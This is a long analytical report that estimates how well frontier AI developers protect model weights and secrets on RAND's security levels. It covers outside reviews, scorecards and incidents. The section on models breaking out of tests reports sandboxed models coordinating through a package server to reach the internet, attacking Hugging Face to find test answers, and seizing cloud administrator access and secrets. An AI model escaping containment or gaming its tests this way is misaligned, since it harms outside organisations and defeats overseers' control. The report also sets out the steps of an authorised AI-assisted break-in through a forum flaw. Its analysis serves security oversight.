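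Some retellings report the rating less precisely. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below Level 3" in the body, which would technically include SL1, and "below" in the summary at the top. EconoTimes and Faisal both give "at or just below," so that is probably closest to what the sources told the newspaper.

The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters because a developer just below it probably can't stop some criminal gangs or insiders. Faisal explains that a lab at level 3 can keep out crime syndicates, and Mehta writes that the companies' existing safeguards may work against cybercriminals. These descriptions could lead readers to think criminals are no longer a problem for the two companies, which the rating supports only if they are actually at SL3. Neither writer mentions insiders when describing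 the level, though Dean thought the companies lacked the protection against insiders that makes up half of SL3.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked into how both companies protect themselves, was more definite than the two unnamed sources. She told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic and OpenAI were "not even fully at Rand SL-3," which strictly puts them at SL2. The word "fully" suggests she thought some of the measures on RAND's list were missing, in which case the companies might still stop most OC3 attackers by other means. She may equally have meant that a capable gang could get in, and the quotation is too short to tell which.

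According to Mehta, Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. She also wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help. Most of these measures are for defending against states, so they are weak evidence of what the companies still lack at SL3. Employee access is the exception, because RAND's SL3 measures already restrict how authorised staff can reach the weights. Mehta notes that the changes could slow the development of new models, which may be why the companies haven't made them.

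Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also told the newspaper that the labs could do much more and that somebody should make them. She said their spending on security does not match what they say about the risks of AI. This criticism is about their priorities and would apply to a company at either SL2 or SL3.

Anthropic's objection about access is serious, but giving reviewers internal access could move the rating in either direction. Without it, reviewers can generally read published policies, interview people and study what is visible from outside, but they cannot see most of a company's controls. Anthropic may deserve a higher level if it has strong defences on an attack route that the reviewers took to be weak. Finding a route they never learned about, however, could only have lowered the rating or left it unchanged.

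The lack of access therefore weakens the more favourable half of the rating most. An outsider can sometimes find enough weaknesses to show that a company is below SL3, but can't show that it is at SL3 without checking all the routes. In Faisal's account, Anthropic doesn't propose a different level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already conceded in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks. The objection concerns only Anthropic's systems, so it doesn't show how much the reviewers saw at OpenAI.

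Another problem is that EconoTimes applies the level to the two labs but the warning about hackers to their AI systems. A company can protect different models to different levels, so a single company-wide level might be an average, the level of the least protected system, or the level of the system the reviewers cared about most.

The reviews came out slightly below the 3.3 that Dean had forecast for the leading American company in December 2026. If the reviewers used RAND's ordinary definition, the shortfall is larger than it appears, since a company at or just below SL3 on RAND's test could be well below level 3 on Dean's. Ladish's prediction that incentives might lead companies to reach about SL3 also looks reasonable so far.

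Two days before the story, America's National Security Agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. That gives foreign states another reason to break into the companies. It makes attacks from RAND's upper classes of attacker more likely, but it doesn't lower any company's security level, because RAND classifies attackers by capability rather than motivation.

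The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* is a weaker source for the same general conclusion. It gives frontier companies a single rating, "broadly equivalent" to SL3, and then lists recent security lapses at individual companies. That rating is loose enough to cover a company slightly below SL3 as well as one slightly above.

### Comparing the placements

The last column of this table translates each estimate into RAND's own levels as closely as the wording allows.

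| Placement | Date | Access and method | Level given | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | Former Anthropic security worker; talked to RAND's authors; insiders not mentioned at level 3 | Most labs between 2 and 3 | SL2 |
| Dean | April 2025, for December 2024 | Own assumptions about staff access; 95% chance of stopping a theft within two months | OpenAI and Anthropic 2; Google perhaps 3; leading Chinese company 0.5 | OpenAI and Anthropic SL2 or SL3; Google perhaps SL3; Chinese company SL1 or lower |
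| Thiergart | May 2025 | Worked with the labs on security; no stated method | Most finishing 2 and moving towards 3; some much lower | Most SL2, perhaps SL3; some SL1 or lower |
| Stein-Perlman | August 2025 | Public documents | OpenAI slightly above 2; Google DeepMind's claim of 2 credible | OpenAI SL2; Google DeepMind SL2 or higher |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | 2026 | No stated method | Frontier companies roughly 3 | SL3, loosely |
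| Reviews in the *Financial Times*, as told by Faisal | December 2026 | Probably by RAND; no internal access, according to Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below 3 | SL2 or SL3 |
| Rosen, as quoted by Mehta | December 2026 | Has studied both companies' practices | OpenAI and Anthropic not fully at 3 | SL2 |

Every estimate places the leading American companies at SL2 or SL3, and differences in definition could account for most of the disagreement. It is more surprising that the estimates barely changed in the nearly three years between Ladish's guess and the reviews, because attackers became far more capable in that time. If both estimates were right, the companies must have improved their defences a great deal just to stay near the top of SL2. Alternatively, people may have kept repeating "between 2 and 3" because it was the accepted answer.

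The table has much less information about the lower end. Dean's lowest placement was for a company that published its weights, and Thiergart didn't name the labs she thought were far behind. The placements alone therefore aren't enough to estimate the gap between the best- and worst-protected developers.

### Why safety scorecards are not placements

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety. These grades don't measure the same thing as RAND's scale, and some barely depend on security, so they are a poor substitute for companies that nobody has placed on that scale.

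AI Lab Watch, the site that Stein-Perlman runs, comes closest to measuring the security gap. Its July 2025 scorecard had a category for preparing for extreme security, in which Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek 0%. The category covered preparing to protect weights and code against top-priority operations by the most capable states, by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research. That is close to preparing for SL5, so the low scores don't show that every company's security was terrible and nearly equal.

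A company at SL3 with no plan for SL5 could score 0%, and so could a company at SL1. Microsoft, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, got the same score as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the two were equally hard to steal from.

Overall scores are even less useful for this purpose. Security preparation carried 12% of the weight in the AI Lab Watch total, so Google DeepMind's security score of 5% added 0.6 points to its overall score of 21%, and Anthropic's 3% added less than 0.4 points to its 27%. Anthropic came first overall mainly because of categories such as risk assessment and support for safety research, and would still have come first if every developer had scored zero on security. Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights largely judgement calls and endorses "the words more than the numbers."

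The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. These grades cover safety in general. OpenAI, for example, led the risk assessment category because it ran a broader set of tests on its models and worked with a range of outside testers, neither of which would prevent theft of its models. A company could fail such an index because it tests its models badly and publishes little, and still guard its weights well.

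The failing grades are weak evidence about security. A company that neglects one kind of safety may well neglect another, so a poor grade might justify a slightly lower estimate of its security. But that is a guess about company culture, and it should count for little against direct evidence about who can access the model weights. Changes in rank are even less informative, because a company can drop three places just because its rivals improve.

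Other scorecards grade documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve companies commit to do in their published safety frameworks. A high score shows that a company has made detailed promises, but it can't set a lower bound on the company's security, for the same reason that a single promise can't.

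General warnings about weak security have a similar limitation. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a 2025 report that found the leading AI data centres vulnerable to sabotage and model theft. According to the report, even the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, probably had the same weaknesses. If this is right, no leading developer was at SL5 in 2025, which every placement in the table already implied.

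### How independent the estimates are

The seven placements roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if seven people had investigated separately. Ladish had discussed security with the people who wrote RAND's report, especially Lahav and Nevo, and said the conversations had influenced his thinking a lot. If Anthropic is right about who did the 2026 reviews, the oldest and newest placements both trace back partly to RAND.

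The 2025 estimates also came from overlapping communities. Dean's polls took place at workshops run by FAR.Labs, a shared workspace belonging to the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI also hosted Thiergart's talk. Thiergart assumed that most of her audience had seen *AI 2027*, the scenario that Dean's forecast accompanied, so she had probably seen his placements before giving her own. Ladish spoke at an effective altruism conference, and Stein-Perlman's post appeared on the movement's forum.

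Thiergart's access made her dependent on the labs in a different way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers at AI labs among more than 50 participants in her project. Her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, mentions more than 100 security specialists from the labs, the US intelligence community and elsewhere, as well as prototype data centres built in coordination with the labs. People in that position learn things that outsiders can't, but they hear much of it from the companies' own staff. They also need those companies to keep cooperating, which gives them a reason not to publish a list of the worst performers.

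A standard formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of agreement. If n equally good estimates of the same quantity have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth as much as this number of independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the seven estimates count as 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75, independent estimates. The formula fits this case only roughly, because the placements have different dates and RAND's levels are ranks. But treating the table as one or two good estimates is probably closer to the truth than counting all seven.

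The December placements may also rest on the same evidence. If Rosen took part in the reviews or had read them, her remark and the account of the two unnamed sources count as one piece of evidence. If she reached her view separately, her remark adds support for the lower half of the rating. The newspaper's two sources may also have relied on the same written review, in which case their agreement confirms what the review found but not that the reviewers were right.

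Most of these authors also want to persuade companies or governments to spend more on security. Ladish's talk was a call to action, Thiergart's project exists to make SL5 possible, and Rosen told the *Financial Times* that "we" had been warning about the problem for years. People with that aim may notice weaknesses more readily than strengths, and agreement among them does not correct for a bias they share. The bias could also run the other way, since someone who gets their information from a company's security team is likely to hear more about what the team has built than about what it has missed.

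## Evidence on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published more about their security than most rivals, but they state their commitments differently. Anthropic specifies the kinds of attackers it expects to stop, OpenAI lists security practices, and Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels.

All three companies reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if competitors don't match them. In the 2025 policies that AI Lab Watch quotes, Anthropic says it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reaches the same capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI says it could also reduce its safeguards, provided it acknowledges doing so, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations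 for the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them. If the best-protected developer used such a clause, the security gap could narrow without the worst-protected developer becoming any safer.

### Anthropic

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers don't match those of RAND's security levels (SLs). Stein-Perlman, for instance, treats ASL-4 as roughly equal to SL5. The ASL-3 security standard took effect in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic thought might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. The standard was meant to keep them from stealing the weights and running the model without its filters.

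Under ASL-3, Anthropic is supposed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The standard covers organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams. It excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from undisclosed software flaws, and insiders who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights."

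A company could meet every ASL-3 requirement and still be at SL2, because ASL-3 makes an exception for insiders and OC3 includes them. ASL-3 also leaves out states and the ten or so groups with state-level resources, which are probably stronger than OC3, but these exceptions don't stop a company from reaching SL3.

Stein-Perlman calls this exception "dubious" in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. Anthropic added the exception just before it had to meet the standard, and he presumes the company couldn't have met the old version. He also argues that the exception probably covers many people, and that a company exposed to many insiders is exposed to many outsiders too, because by default a hacker can take over an insider's computer or account.

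The argument depends on how much a hijacked account can do. An employee can touch a hardware key, enter the building and persuade a colleague to approve a request, while a hacker in another country may have only the employee's password. If Anthropic requires those steps for access to the weights, it could stop most account thieves and still be vulnerable to a real insider. Stein-Perlman's qualifier "by default" allows for this, and outsiders don't know how much Anthropic's security differs from that default.

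The exception also has some merit. The extremists that ASL-3 was meant to stop would have had trouble placing someone inside Anthropic, and admitting a weakness is more honest than claiming protection that doesn't exist. These points support the standard as a precaution against home-made bioweapons, but they don't help Anthropic's case for SL3.

The number of people covered makes a large difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each insider has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or being used by someone who does, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one theft among n insiders is then

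1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to about 5% a year for 50 people and 39% for 500. A company that gave only a few dozen employees access to the weights might therefore be able to tolerate an exception that would be reckless at a company that gave access to hundreds.

Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects this to continue (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Someone who got a research job under a false identity could become the kind of insider that ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic says it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, which would reduce the danger by an unknown amount.

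ASL-3 was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 version, Anthropic also promised a future ASL-4 standard that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries," with details to come later. AI Lab Watch considered this no better than "trust us" without more of a plan. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development and promising regular public risk reports. It published one that month, which opens with the danger of sabotage by Anthropic's own models, and another in August.

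The August report still said that Anthropic's safeguards do not cover states using novel attacks, which is close to an admission that the company is below SL4. The report's other exclusion, for "sophisticated" insiders, is harder to match to a security level. It sounds narrower than the 2025 exception, which depended on a person's access, not their skill. RAND's OC3 insiders have little money or skill, so a company that stopped ordinary insiders but not sophisticated ones could be at SL3. It is unclear whether Anthropic stops ordinary insiders.

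One weakness described in the August report is that offline monitoring (checks made after the event) did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026). The monitoring may be mainly for catching misbehaving models, but an employee who misused one of those clusters might also go unnoticed.

The report also describes a small accidental test of the company's access controls. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, someone outside Anthropic told the company in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks,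 and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip.

Nobody took weights or got into Anthropic's core networks. An API key lets its holder query a model but not copy it, so the incident barely affects Anthropic's placement. It does suggest that Anthropic can act fast once it knows of a problem but is less good at noticing one, since it learned about these contractors from an outsider. Contractors are fairly weak attackers with some initial access, so they are a reasonable stand-in for ordinary insiders.

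The evidence on Anthropic is consistent with either SL2 or SL3. Anthropic would be at SL1 only if its claims about cybercrime groups were badly wrong, and nobody has published evidence of that. SL2 seems somewhat more likely than SL3 because of the insiders, and the reviews reported in December 2026 are consistent with both.

### OpenAI

OpenAI sets out its "High" security standard in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. AI Lab Watch finds the standard's themes reasonable, but so vague that it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI was meeting the standard. OpenAI also doesn't say which attackers the standard is meant to protect against.

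That omission makes the standard hard to match to a RAND security level, because RAND defines its levels by which attackers a company can stop. For example, a company could satisfy a rule to restrict access to sensitive systems by limiting access to 40 people, or by giving 2,000 people a password and a training video. The first approach might stop a criminal gang, but the second wouldn't.

In the standard, OpenAI says it will publicly summarise its security findings, including key metrics from internal and independent audits. A detailed enough summary might let outsiders judge how well protected OpenAI is, although AI Lab Watch says that OpenAI has ignored similar commitments in the past.

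The statements OpenAI released with its models have added little. In mid-2025, when ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 became its first models with possibly dangerous biological capabilities, OpenAI said that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It did not name an attacker there or in its 2026 statement about the security controls for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also rated Astra's hacking abilities "Critical," the category above High. In 2025, it had not yet defined a security standard for that category and had said only that it would write one.

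Staff accounts are more specific but hard to translate into a security level. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with the matter who say some employees were raising security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The concerns were about access to code, research documents and internal tools, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI replies that it protects its sensitive systems. The complaints are now old, and they concern OpenAI's methods more than its model weights.

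The recording device that OpenAI found in an executive conference room and disclosed in October 2026 was also mainly a risk to its methods. Such a device can pick up research plans, and perhaps a password if somebody reads one aloud, but it can't copy the model weights. A spy agency, a rival or an annoyed employee could have planted it, so it is weak evidence of how strong an attacker OpenAI can stop.

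In July 2024 the *New York Times* revealed an attack on OpenAI that the company had kept quiet, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI believed that the intruder was a single individual with no ties to a foreign power, and so did not consider the attack a threat to national security. If OpenAI was right, the breach is stronger evidence of weak security than a state attack would have been, because a lone individual usually has fewer resources. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, had warned that Chinese intelligence might be able to get into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI fired him, but a spokesperson said that the warning was not the reason.

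### The Hacktron break-in

The best outside test of OpenAI came in July 2026 from Hacktron, a small security company. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes the attackers as three cybersecurity researchers in India. They had permission to look for flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty.

Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, gives the steps:

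1. The researchers started with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on software called Discourse and lets people sign in with an OpenAI account. They suspected that the forum could be a way into other OpenAI services.
2. They found a flaw in how Discourse handles uploaded images. Claude Opus 4.8 struggled to turn it into a reliable attack, so they switched to the newly released Opus 5, which took about four hours to break into a test forum of their own. On 25 July they used the attack on OpenAI's forum.
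3. A separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged into the forum. The account holders didn't have to click on anything. (Codex is OpenAI's programming assistant.)
4. One of these people worked at OpenAI and had connected Codex to the company's private code. Through that account the researchers proposed a harmless change to the code, to prove that they had got in, and then stopped.

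All of this took less than 72 hours. The accounts differ on whether the researchers read any code. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading it. 张 writes in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s story, that they read files by asking ChatGPT for them and gave up when they realised the material might be sensitive. OpenAI's review found that they had read a limited amount of code and of information about its private repositories.

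The code was in a "monorepo," a single repository for many projects. People familiar with OpenAI told the *Journal* that the monorepo contains algorithmic secrets that make the company's models faster and more efficient, but no weights. The break-in is therefore stronger evidence about how well OpenAI protects its methods than about its protection of model weights.

Hacktron's effort was closest to RAND's OC2 class. Three people worked for under three days, a total of less than nine person-days, while RAND allows several weeks for that class. They were skilled and had a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers only to vetted security researchers, but Opus 5 did the part that Opus 4.8 couldn't. Hacktron's chief technology officer described the team as three ordinary people with Claude and Codex subscriptions. Criminals can buy similar AI-assisted access on online forums for as little as $800,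 according to figures that 张 cites from the security company ThreatDown.

If attackers of that class could read much of the monorepo, OpenAI's protection of its methods was at the lowest of the five levels for algorithmic secrets in July 2026. The main uncertainty is how much they could read. OpenAI says the researchers read only a limited amount, but the researchers chose to stop, so nobody knows what would have kept a thief from reading more.

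For the weights, the attacker would have needed to get further. The chance of a theft along this route is the chance of reaching the code multiplied by the chance of getting from the code to the weights:

P(weights) = P(code) × P(weights | code)

Suppose, for illustration, that an OC2 attacker had an 80% chance of reaching the code before OpenAI fixed the flaws. If the remaining defences let such an attacker through 30% of the time, the attacker's overall chance of reaching the weights was 24%, and OpenAI could still probably stop the attack. If they let the attacker through 70% of the time, the overall chance was 56%, and OpenAI was below SL2. Because the code was so easy to reach, OpenAI's security level depended almost entirely on the defences between the code and the weights.

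A thief could have gone further by searching the code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there, or by slipping in a malicious change. The second is harder, because a proposed change normally does nothing until someone accepts it, and OpenAI did not accept Hacktron's. The researchers also pointed out that people connect ChatGPT and Codex to other services, so stolen accounts could have given access to Slack messages and email. Reading a company's internal messages helps an attacker trick its staff.

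OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report and paid a bounty of $6,500. It also cancelled the affected login tokens and narrowed what forum tokens could do, according to 第一财经's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026). After this break-in and the escape of its own models earlier in July, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said they had found and fixed several serious problems.

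A fast fix is good, but it closes only one route. Reassigning a quarter of production engineers is more informative, because a company wouldn't take so many people off its products unless it thought its defences needed a lot of work. OpenAI is presumably more secure now than it was in July, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* story, says that independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI and that the company at first dismissed their findings. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports. In November it announced that researchers from the firm Cathedral Systems would work with its teams in a new security drive, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). If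 OpenAI publishes the results, this work could eventually give outsiders an independent check on its security, which they now lack.

For July 2026, the evidence is consistent with OpenAI being at SL1, SL2 or SL3. SL1 is plausible because an OC2-like team got most of the way through the outer defences in three days. It is less likely for December, after the repairs and the reviews that put the company near SL3. SL2 is the best single guess for both dates. OpenAI would be at SL3 only if it had kept its weights well separated from the code, messages and ordinary staff accounts that Hacktron could reach, which is possible but which OpenAI has not demonstrated.

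### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three that states its plans in RAND's terms. Its Frontier Safety Framework lists several "critical capability levels," points at which a model could become dangerous in a particular way, and recommends a security level for each. The lowest recommendation, controls "generally aligned with RAND SL 2," applies to models that might help people make biological weapons. The recommendation rises to about SL3 for models that come close to taking over AI research, and to about SL4 for those that can "fully automate" it at a competitive cost. The 2025 version that AI Lab Watch describes never recommends SL5.

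These recommendations do not establish Google DeepMind's current security level. The company could still be at SL2 when a model needing SL4 arrives, because the model could reach the threshold before the company has built the defences, and because the company repeatedly says its planned responses are only recommendations. AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible and no way for outsiders to hold the company to them.

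The SL2 claim that Stein-Perlman found credible in August 2025 was about security at the time and covered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. He still thought SL2 was inadequate for a model that might help with biological weapons, because criminals could steal the weights and publish them.

People who place Google above SL2 usually argue that it was a very large and frequently attacked company long before it had valuable model weights. In 2010 it disclosed that hackers in China had broken in and stolen intellectual property. It spent the following years rebuilding its internal network so that a computer no longer gets special access by being inside a Google office. It also designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on other companies' data centres, so a thief could target more people and places.

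This is a decent reason to expect Google to be above average, but it concerns the company as a whole, and a research team that wants to move fast can get exceptions from company-wide rules. Google is also far larger than the other two, with more staff and more forgotten servers. It sells a version of Gemini that customers can run on their own premises, so copies of some weights are outside its buildings. Stein-Perlman notes that even Google doesn't claim to be secure against a motivated non-state attacker, which is roughly what the part of SL3 that deals with criminals requires.

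The main evidence on the other side is the theft by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to US prosecutors, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with technology companies in China. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

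Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google didn't notice until the end of 2023, months after most of the copying. Prosecutors also said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

Ding had little or no budget and no special hacking skill, which makes him a clear example of an OC3 insider. His success shows that in 2022 and 2023 Google could not reliably stop such a person from taking secrets he could read for his job. That weakens the argument from maturity, because a mature security department should catch an employee who uploads confidential files for a year.

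The theft is much weaker evidence about the security of weights. A terabyte of weights is too large to paste into a notes app, and a company can keep weights on a few servers that most engineers never access, whereas chip engineers need to read chip documents to do their jobs. The theft also happened more than three years ago, and Google has had good reason to monitor uploads more closely since then. Google also eventually caught the thief, which another developer might not have done.

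SL2 and SL3 are both plausible for Google DeepMind. The company's own claim and its general reputation make SL1 unlikely. SL3 is at least as plausible for Google as for Anthropic, though the case for Google rests largely on what kind of company it is, whereas Anthropic has described its defences in more detail and acknowledged their limits. Public evidence doesn't strictly rule out SL4, because Google hasn't published an admission like Anthropic's about states, but nobody has given a good reason to believe Google meets that level.

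### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Developers test hacking ability by giving a model break-in exercises inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep it away from real systems. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) suggests that Google has had a similar problem.

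| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How models got online | They exploited flaws in a server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes | A misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment |
| Earliest known sign | 12 May | April |
| When the company began to uncover the break-ins | 19 July | 23 July or later |
| What the models got into | OpenAI's own research systems, the AI platform Hugging Face, and customers of two other services | Three outside organisations |

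The OpenAI case gives more evidence about a developer's own defences. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models in separate tests began using the package server as a message board to share ways of reaching the internet. On 4 July their activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the models restarted the message board the day the new server was ready. They then attacked Hugging Face, mostly to find answers to their test questions.

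On 19 July they used a recently disclosed Linux flaw to attack the machine running their sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that from there they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. An alert that day led to the investigation that ended the episode.

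OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw a model using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July crash didn't grasp what that meant. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The Straits Times adds that two employees had emailed top executives about security months before, and that executives wanted the tests to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time.

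A model in a sandbox is somewhat like a very junior insider, able to run programs on a company machine but not supposed to reach anything important. OpenAI's models went from that position to having administrator powers in part of its cloud, partly by using a flaw that was already public. This is evidence against OpenAI meeting the insider half of SL3. The comparison isn't exact, since few human insiders could match a large group of models working around the clock. But a thief who got into the same network could have used the same flaw.

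The episode is not evidence that anyone could have stolen OpenAI's weights. Axios lists credentials, stored secrets, internal data and code among the things the models reached, but doesn't mention weights. The cluster they took over supported the virtual machines for tests, and OpenAI may well keep its weights elsewhere. The size of the weights would also have made them difficult to get out, since the package server had already crashed once under the models' traffic. Some of the 956 secrets may have helped the models reach the weights, but the models were looking for test answers and perhaps never tried.

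OpenAI's response included "further controlling access to model weights." This implies that access had been looser than the company now wants, which slightly favours SL2 over SL3 for the months before. It is also concerning that, within a single week, models in a sandbox gained administrator powers and Hacktron got into an employee's account from a public forum. Nobody has shown that an attacker could have combined the two routes.

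Anthropic's incidents reveal less about its defences because the models started in an outside firm's environment and broke into other people's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

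A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the first incident went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The letter also says there is no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Counting the contractors whom an outsider reported, Anthropic needed a prompt from outside in two cases in 2026. Neither case involved the weights, which a company may watch far more closely than its test runs. But an insider who copied the weights slowly would be relying on this kind of inattention.

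### Former spies on the payroll

Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* article from November 2026, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated public meeting rooms from private ones. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has a national security advisory council that includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

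Anthropic's internal-risk jobs are the most relevant to its security level because they address the insiders that its 2025 standard left out, but hiring people doesn't show that Anthropic has solved the problem. Board members and advisers are even weaker evidence, since they may meet only a few times a year and don't configure servers.

Such hires also take time to have an effect. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. He had been there for almost a year when Hacktron got in, and longer when OpenAI disclosed the recording device. The forum flaw was probably outside his job, but the device in the conference room is harder to excuse.

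## Evidence on xAI, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers

The worst-protected frontier developer is probably one of seven companies outside the leading three: xAI, Meta and Mistral in the West, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in China. Public evidence doesn't show which of them is the worst protected, and it is so limited that most of them could be at SL1, SL2 or SL3. A company's age and size are probably a better guide to its security than its country. Meta and Alibaba had large security departments long before they had valuable models, while the other five are fairly young AI companies.

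### What open-weight developers still have to protect

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no security level applies to that model, because anyone can download it. The developer's security level then describes only how well it protects the models it keeps for itself, models awaiting release and algorithmic secrets.

A developer may keep a model's weights private for only a short time before releasing them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that Moonshot had begun selling access to its new flagship and had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. The weights were well worth stealing during those two weeks, because Kimi was ahead of leading American models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Willison cites scores of 55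 for Kimi and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A short period of secrecy makes theft less likely without making a company any more secure. If h is the chance of a theft in any one month and the weights stay secret for t months, the chance of losing them while they are secret is

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

A hypothetical company with a 5% monthly risk of theft that publishes its weights after two months has about a 10% chance of losing them before then, while one with a 2% monthly risk that keeps its weights secret for a year has about a 22% chance. The first company is less likely to lose a secret model, but it still belongs lower on RAND's scale, which ranks companies by the attackers they can stop, because its defences are weaker.

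Publishing weights also reveals some of the methods behind them, since anyone can study the architecture. DeepSeek went further and published a detailed paper on how it trained R1, its reasoning model. Even a very open company may still have secrets to protect, because it can keep its training code, data recipes, failed experiments and next model private.

At least two of the seven now keep their strongest models closed. Meta unveiled two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October 2026, a few days before it published the weaker Muse Spark Open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks the closed pair behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept its weights closed, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). That was a change from August, when Alibaba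 had promised to publish its previous flagship within about a week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026).

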